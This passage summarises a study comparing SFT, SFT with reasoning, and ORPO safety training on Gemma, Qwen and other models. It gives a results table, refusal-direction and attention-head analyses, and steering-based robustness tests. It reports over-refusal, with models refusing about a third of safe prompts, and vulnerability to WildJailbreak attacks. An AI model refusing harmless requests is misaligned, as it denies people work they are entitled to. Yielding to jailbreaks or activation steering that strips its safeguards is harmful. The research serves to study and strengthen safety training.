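| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
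| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Training with ORPO gave the most resistance to jailbreaks on all three models, but the trained models still refused about a third of the safe prompts. On Gemma, SFT with reasoning almost eliminated over-refusal but left the model much more vulnerable to WildJailbreak.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on 256 pairs of prompts. They computed a "refusal direction" at each layer by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal from SFT and ORPO peaked in a band of layers and then declined, whereas the signal from SFT with reasoning grew gradually across the network.

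The researchers also replaced activations in one run of a model with those from another to test which parts affected refusals. In the Llama model, ordinary SFT left a large role for one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Its effect against refusing was 0.33, compared with 0.20 after SFT with reasoning and 0.15 after ORPO. In the model trained with reasoning, a feed-forward block near the end of the network had the most influence. The pattern was different in Gemma, so the effect of a training method depends partly on the model.

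Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability and allowed small, targeted corrections all at once. They attribute the internal differences to the training method, but ORPO was also trained on different data. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts matched to the BeaverTails safety dataset. The different data could partly explain ORPO's different balance of safety and over-refusal.

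In the study's robustness tests, Nguyen and colleagues steered models by adding a vector to their activations rather than training them further, so a refusal mechanism that resists steering might still disappear under fine-tuning. They excluded online methods, including PPO and GRPO, because repeated sampling and reward updates would have made the comparison harder to control. PPO and GRPO train on the policy's own responses, so they could produce internal patterns unlike those of any method in the table.
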